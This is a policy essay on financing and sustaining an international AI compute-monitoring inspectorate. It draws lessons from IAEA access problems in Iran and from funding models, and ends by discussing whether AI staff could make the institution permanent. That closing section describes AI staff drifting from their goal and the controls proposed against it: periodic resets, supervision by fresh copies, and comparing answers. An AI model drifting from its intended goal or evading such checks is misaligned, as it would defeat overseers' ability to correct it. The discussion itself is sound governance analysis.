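Money doesn't help if a state refuses to admit inspectors. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. By November 2025, inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities (IAEA, 2025), but Iran has kept them out of the bombed ones. The IAEA stopped all field work in the country in February 2026 because of renewed fighting, and resumed it around the start of June with one routine inspection at the Bushehr nuclear power plant (IAEA, 2026). *West presses Iran at IAEA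 to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported in November that Bushehr was still the only site inspectors had visited in the previous quarter.

The IAEA has therefore lost "continuity of knowledge", an unbroken record of where the nuclear material is. That material includes about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent, a short step from weapons grade. The agency doesn't know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which its inspectors were due to visit on the day the 2025 strikes began, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

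Inspectors should normally check such uranium every month, so they had missed about 17 checks by November. At the IAEA's full average cost of about €75,000 per field check, these would have cost roughly €1.3 million. The United States has recently offered up to $20 million, more than ten times as much, for information about Iran's nuclear programme, although the reward covers the whole programme.

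The United States, Britain, France and Germany say no technical obstacle prevents inspections. The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, told the UN Security Council that Iran was legally obliged to grant access (Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026)). Iran replies that it can't discuss monitoring while the American president threatens to attack its nuclear facilities. It also fears that others will misuse confidential information about those facilities.

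Iran may also want to hide what remains of its uranium. But fear of attack could undermine a compute treaty too. MIRI's draft permits military strikes as a last resort, and a register of data centres would give a rival a list of targets. Satellites can already find most of the largest campuses, so this fear would matter most for smaller sites.

A long gap in inspections would do more harm in a compute regime than in a nuclear one. If inspectors find all the uranium when they return, they can be fairly confident that nobody has made it into a bomb. But they could not tell from a count of chips how the chips had been used, unless trustworthy logs had survived. The monitoring body would also have to keep paying its inspectors during the gap so that they could return at short notice, as the IAEA says its own inspectors can.

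### Who could pay

Some costs of the extended design, such as intelligence and export enforcement, would stay in national budgets, and chip owners would pay others directly. The rest, mainly inspectors, devices, the chip registry and headquarters, would cost about $1.3 billion a year in the middle estimate. The table shows several ways to raise that money.

| Method | Contribution needed | What could interrupt it |
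|---|---|---|
| Membership dues based on each country's compute | $940 million from the United States, $130 million from China | A legislature withholds payment |
| Fee on new chips | $100 per chip | Chip sales fall |
| Annual fee on chips in use | $33 per H100-equivalent | Owners hide chips or lobby for a lower fee |
| Charges to inspected AI companies | $29 million from each of 45 companies | Companies merge, move or go bankrupt |
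| One dominant state | $1.3 billion | A new government changes priorities |

Curl recommends dues that rise with what a member gains from the organisation. The International Maritime Organization, for example, charges states by the tonnage of their merchant fleets. Basing dues on compute would follow the same principle, but the United States has about 72 per cent of the world's AI compute. Congress would probably object to paying that share, given the complaints about paying a fifth of the CTBTO's budget.

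Curl also wants penalties for states that don't pay, with some flexibility for those that can't. For example, Greece negotiated a temporary suspension of its payments to the European physics laboratory CERN in 2011, during its debt crisis. Organisations usually punish non-payers by suspending their votes or services. A compute inspectorate shouldn't suspend inspections as a penalty, because a violator would welcome that. Restricting a non-payer's purchases of new chips would be a better penalty, at least for countries that don't make their own.

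Voluntary donations are the least suitable source of money. They provide more than 75 per cent of the World Health Organization's budget, and Curl reports concerns that the WHO delayed declaring the coronavirus pandemic a global emergency for fear of losing Chinese money. An inspectorate may have to accuse its largest donors, so Curl recommends that an AI organisation be able to do its core work without donations.

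A fee on each chip sold would avoid annual votes, and buyers could easily afford it, since $100 is about 0.3 per cent of the price of an H100. However, the fee would raise half as much if sales halved, while the chips already installed would still need monitoring. An annual fee on chips in use would provide steadier revenue. Each year, a campus of 100,000 H100-equivalents would pay about $3.3 million, compared with the $780 million in value its chips would lose. The five largest owners would pay about 71 per cent of the total, which would give them influence over the body that inspects them.

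Charging companies for audits would raise far less unless the charges were very high. Curl assumes an audit costs $200,000. At that price, the 45 or so companies able to build their own large models would together pay roughly $10 million a year. Charges that covered the full cost of inspection would raise more, and American nuclear plants already fund most of their regulator's budget this way. But the operators of secret sites would pay no fees, so someone else would have to fund the search for those sites.

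If one dominant state funded the monitoring, it would not need to collect money from other governments. A state guarding a monopoly would also have a strong reason to keep paying. But its search alone could cost nearly $9.3 billion a year, and its legislature could still cut the budget.

### What a permanent cost is worth today

Governments could avoid repeated budget votes by creating a fund at the start and paying for monitoring out of its returns. The amount needed is the present value of all future costs. If the first payment is C, due in a year, and the cost then grows at a rate g while the fund earns a return r, the present value is

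C/(1 + r) + C(1 + g)/(1 + r)² + C(1 + g)²/(1 + r)³ + … = C/(r − g)

Each term equals the one before it multiplied by (1 + g)/(1 + r). If g is less than r, the terms shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. If g equals or exceeds r, they never shrink, and no fund is large enough to cover them all.

The table assumes the fund earns 3 per cent a year above inflation. It uses the middle annual estimates without AI savings ($340 million, $2.9 billion and $9.8 billion).

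| Yearly growth in cost above inflation | Narrow | Extended | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5% | $4.3 billion | $36 billion | $120 billion |
| 0% | $11 billion | $97 billion | $330 billion |
| 1% | $17 billion | $145 billion | $490 billion |
| 2% | $34 billion | $290 billion | $980 billion |
| 2.9% | $340 billion | $2.9 trillion | $9.8 trillion |
| 3% or more | No finite value | No finite value | No finite value |

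If its annual cost did not grow, the extended design would need a fund of $97 billion, slightly less than American intelligence agencies received in 2025. If the cost grew by 2 per cent a year, the fund would have to be three times as large, and about three-quarters of it would be for costs more than 30 years away.

A few years of fast growth at the start would also raise the total cost considerably. If the cost of the extended design grew 1.6-fold a year for five years, in line with the number of chips, and then stayed level, its present value would be about $915 billion instead of $97 billion. This overstates the likely increase, because the costs of inspectors and intelligence would not grow as fast as the number of chips.

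A cost with no finite present value can still be affordable each year. If monitoring costs and world output both grew by 3 per cent a year, monitoring would always take the same share of output. Governments could pay for it each year from taxes or fees, but they couldn't pay for it all in advance. A fund set up to pay for monitoring would also have political risks, since the country that held its investments could freeze them.

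### Whether AI staff would make the institution last

Institutions also change because staff retire and their successors may have different goals. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove this source of change. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. They think an institution staffed by such systems could pursue the same goal, such as enforcing a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction, for millions and perhaps trillions of years.

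Their argument starts with preserving the goal itself. Computers can store many copies of it, compare them and correct any that differ from the majority. If each of three copies has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of corruption, the chance that at least two are corrupt is about three in a million. More copies lower the risk further, and keeping them in different places protects them from local disasters. The copies could include entire AI minds, which could judge how the goal applied to situations its founders did not foresee.

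AI staff could still drift from the goal as they learned about the world. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest regularly resetting them to an earlier, tested state, and having less experienced copies supervise those that have changed more. For an important decision, the institution could start several fresh copies, explain the situation to each in a different way and compare their answers. If the answers differed, it could choose a cautious option.

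The last step is to protect the institution from outsiders. The authors assume that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to create it and give it the means to defend itself. With overwhelming power and loyal AI staff, it would no longer need anyone else's cooperation. They argue that such an institution is feasible but don't claim it is likely.

An ordinary compute inspectorate would not meet that last condition, because even with AI staff it would depend on governments for money and access. AI staff would cost less and need no pensions, but better staff would not have made the IAEA's members pay on time or persuaded Iran to admit inspectors. The argument therefore applies better to a dominant state, or to a treaty whose members had given the inspectorate its own income and armed forces.

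It also assumes that developers can make AI reliably pursue an intended goal. MIRI wants to restrict AI largely because nobody can yet do this, so an inspectorate that could trust AI staff for centuries might have lost its main reason to exist. This objection isn't decisive, because Finnveden and colleagues' argument requires only systems of roughly human ability, which the institution could test slowly and at great expense. Making such systems reliable may be possible long before anyone can build a safe superintelligence. Governments might also want to keep monitoring to prevent misuse.

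Holden Karnofsky, who has written about the long-term effects of AI, agrees that technology could remove many causes of instability, including ageing, natural disasters and a government's inability to see what is happening. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he considers competition between societies the hardest cause to remove, because rivals could still attack or threaten each other. That competition might end if one power gained a decisive lead or the major powers made a binding agreement. A compute treaty between the United States and China would begin while the two were still competing.

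In *Will World Government Rot?*, the economist Robin Hanson raises a different problem, that global governance might decay as large software systems do. These systems become harder to change as programmers add features, because parts that were once separate come to depend on one another. Owners eventually replace most of them. Hanson sees similar decay in legal systems, firms and empires. He leaves open whether a simple design made of separate parts would prevent it.

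Storing perfect copies of a goal does not solve this problem, because the rules and equipment that serve the goal still have to change. A compute regime would have to keep revising its thresholds, its definition of an AI chip and its monitoring devices. Finnveden and colleagues point out that an institution could avoid such changes by halting technological progress altogether. That would cost the world far more than monitoring, and the regime would also have to prevent progress in secret laboratories.

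One argument against making a monitoring body so durable is that governments that can withhold money can stop an inspectorate that abuses its powers or enforces an outdated rule, although they can also weaken a useful one. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could resist all changes except those it accepts as legitimate, such as the results of democratic votes. A compute treaty could let its members revise the rules or end the regime by vote, while automatic fees paid for the work in between, so that members could not weaken the inspectorate by paying late.
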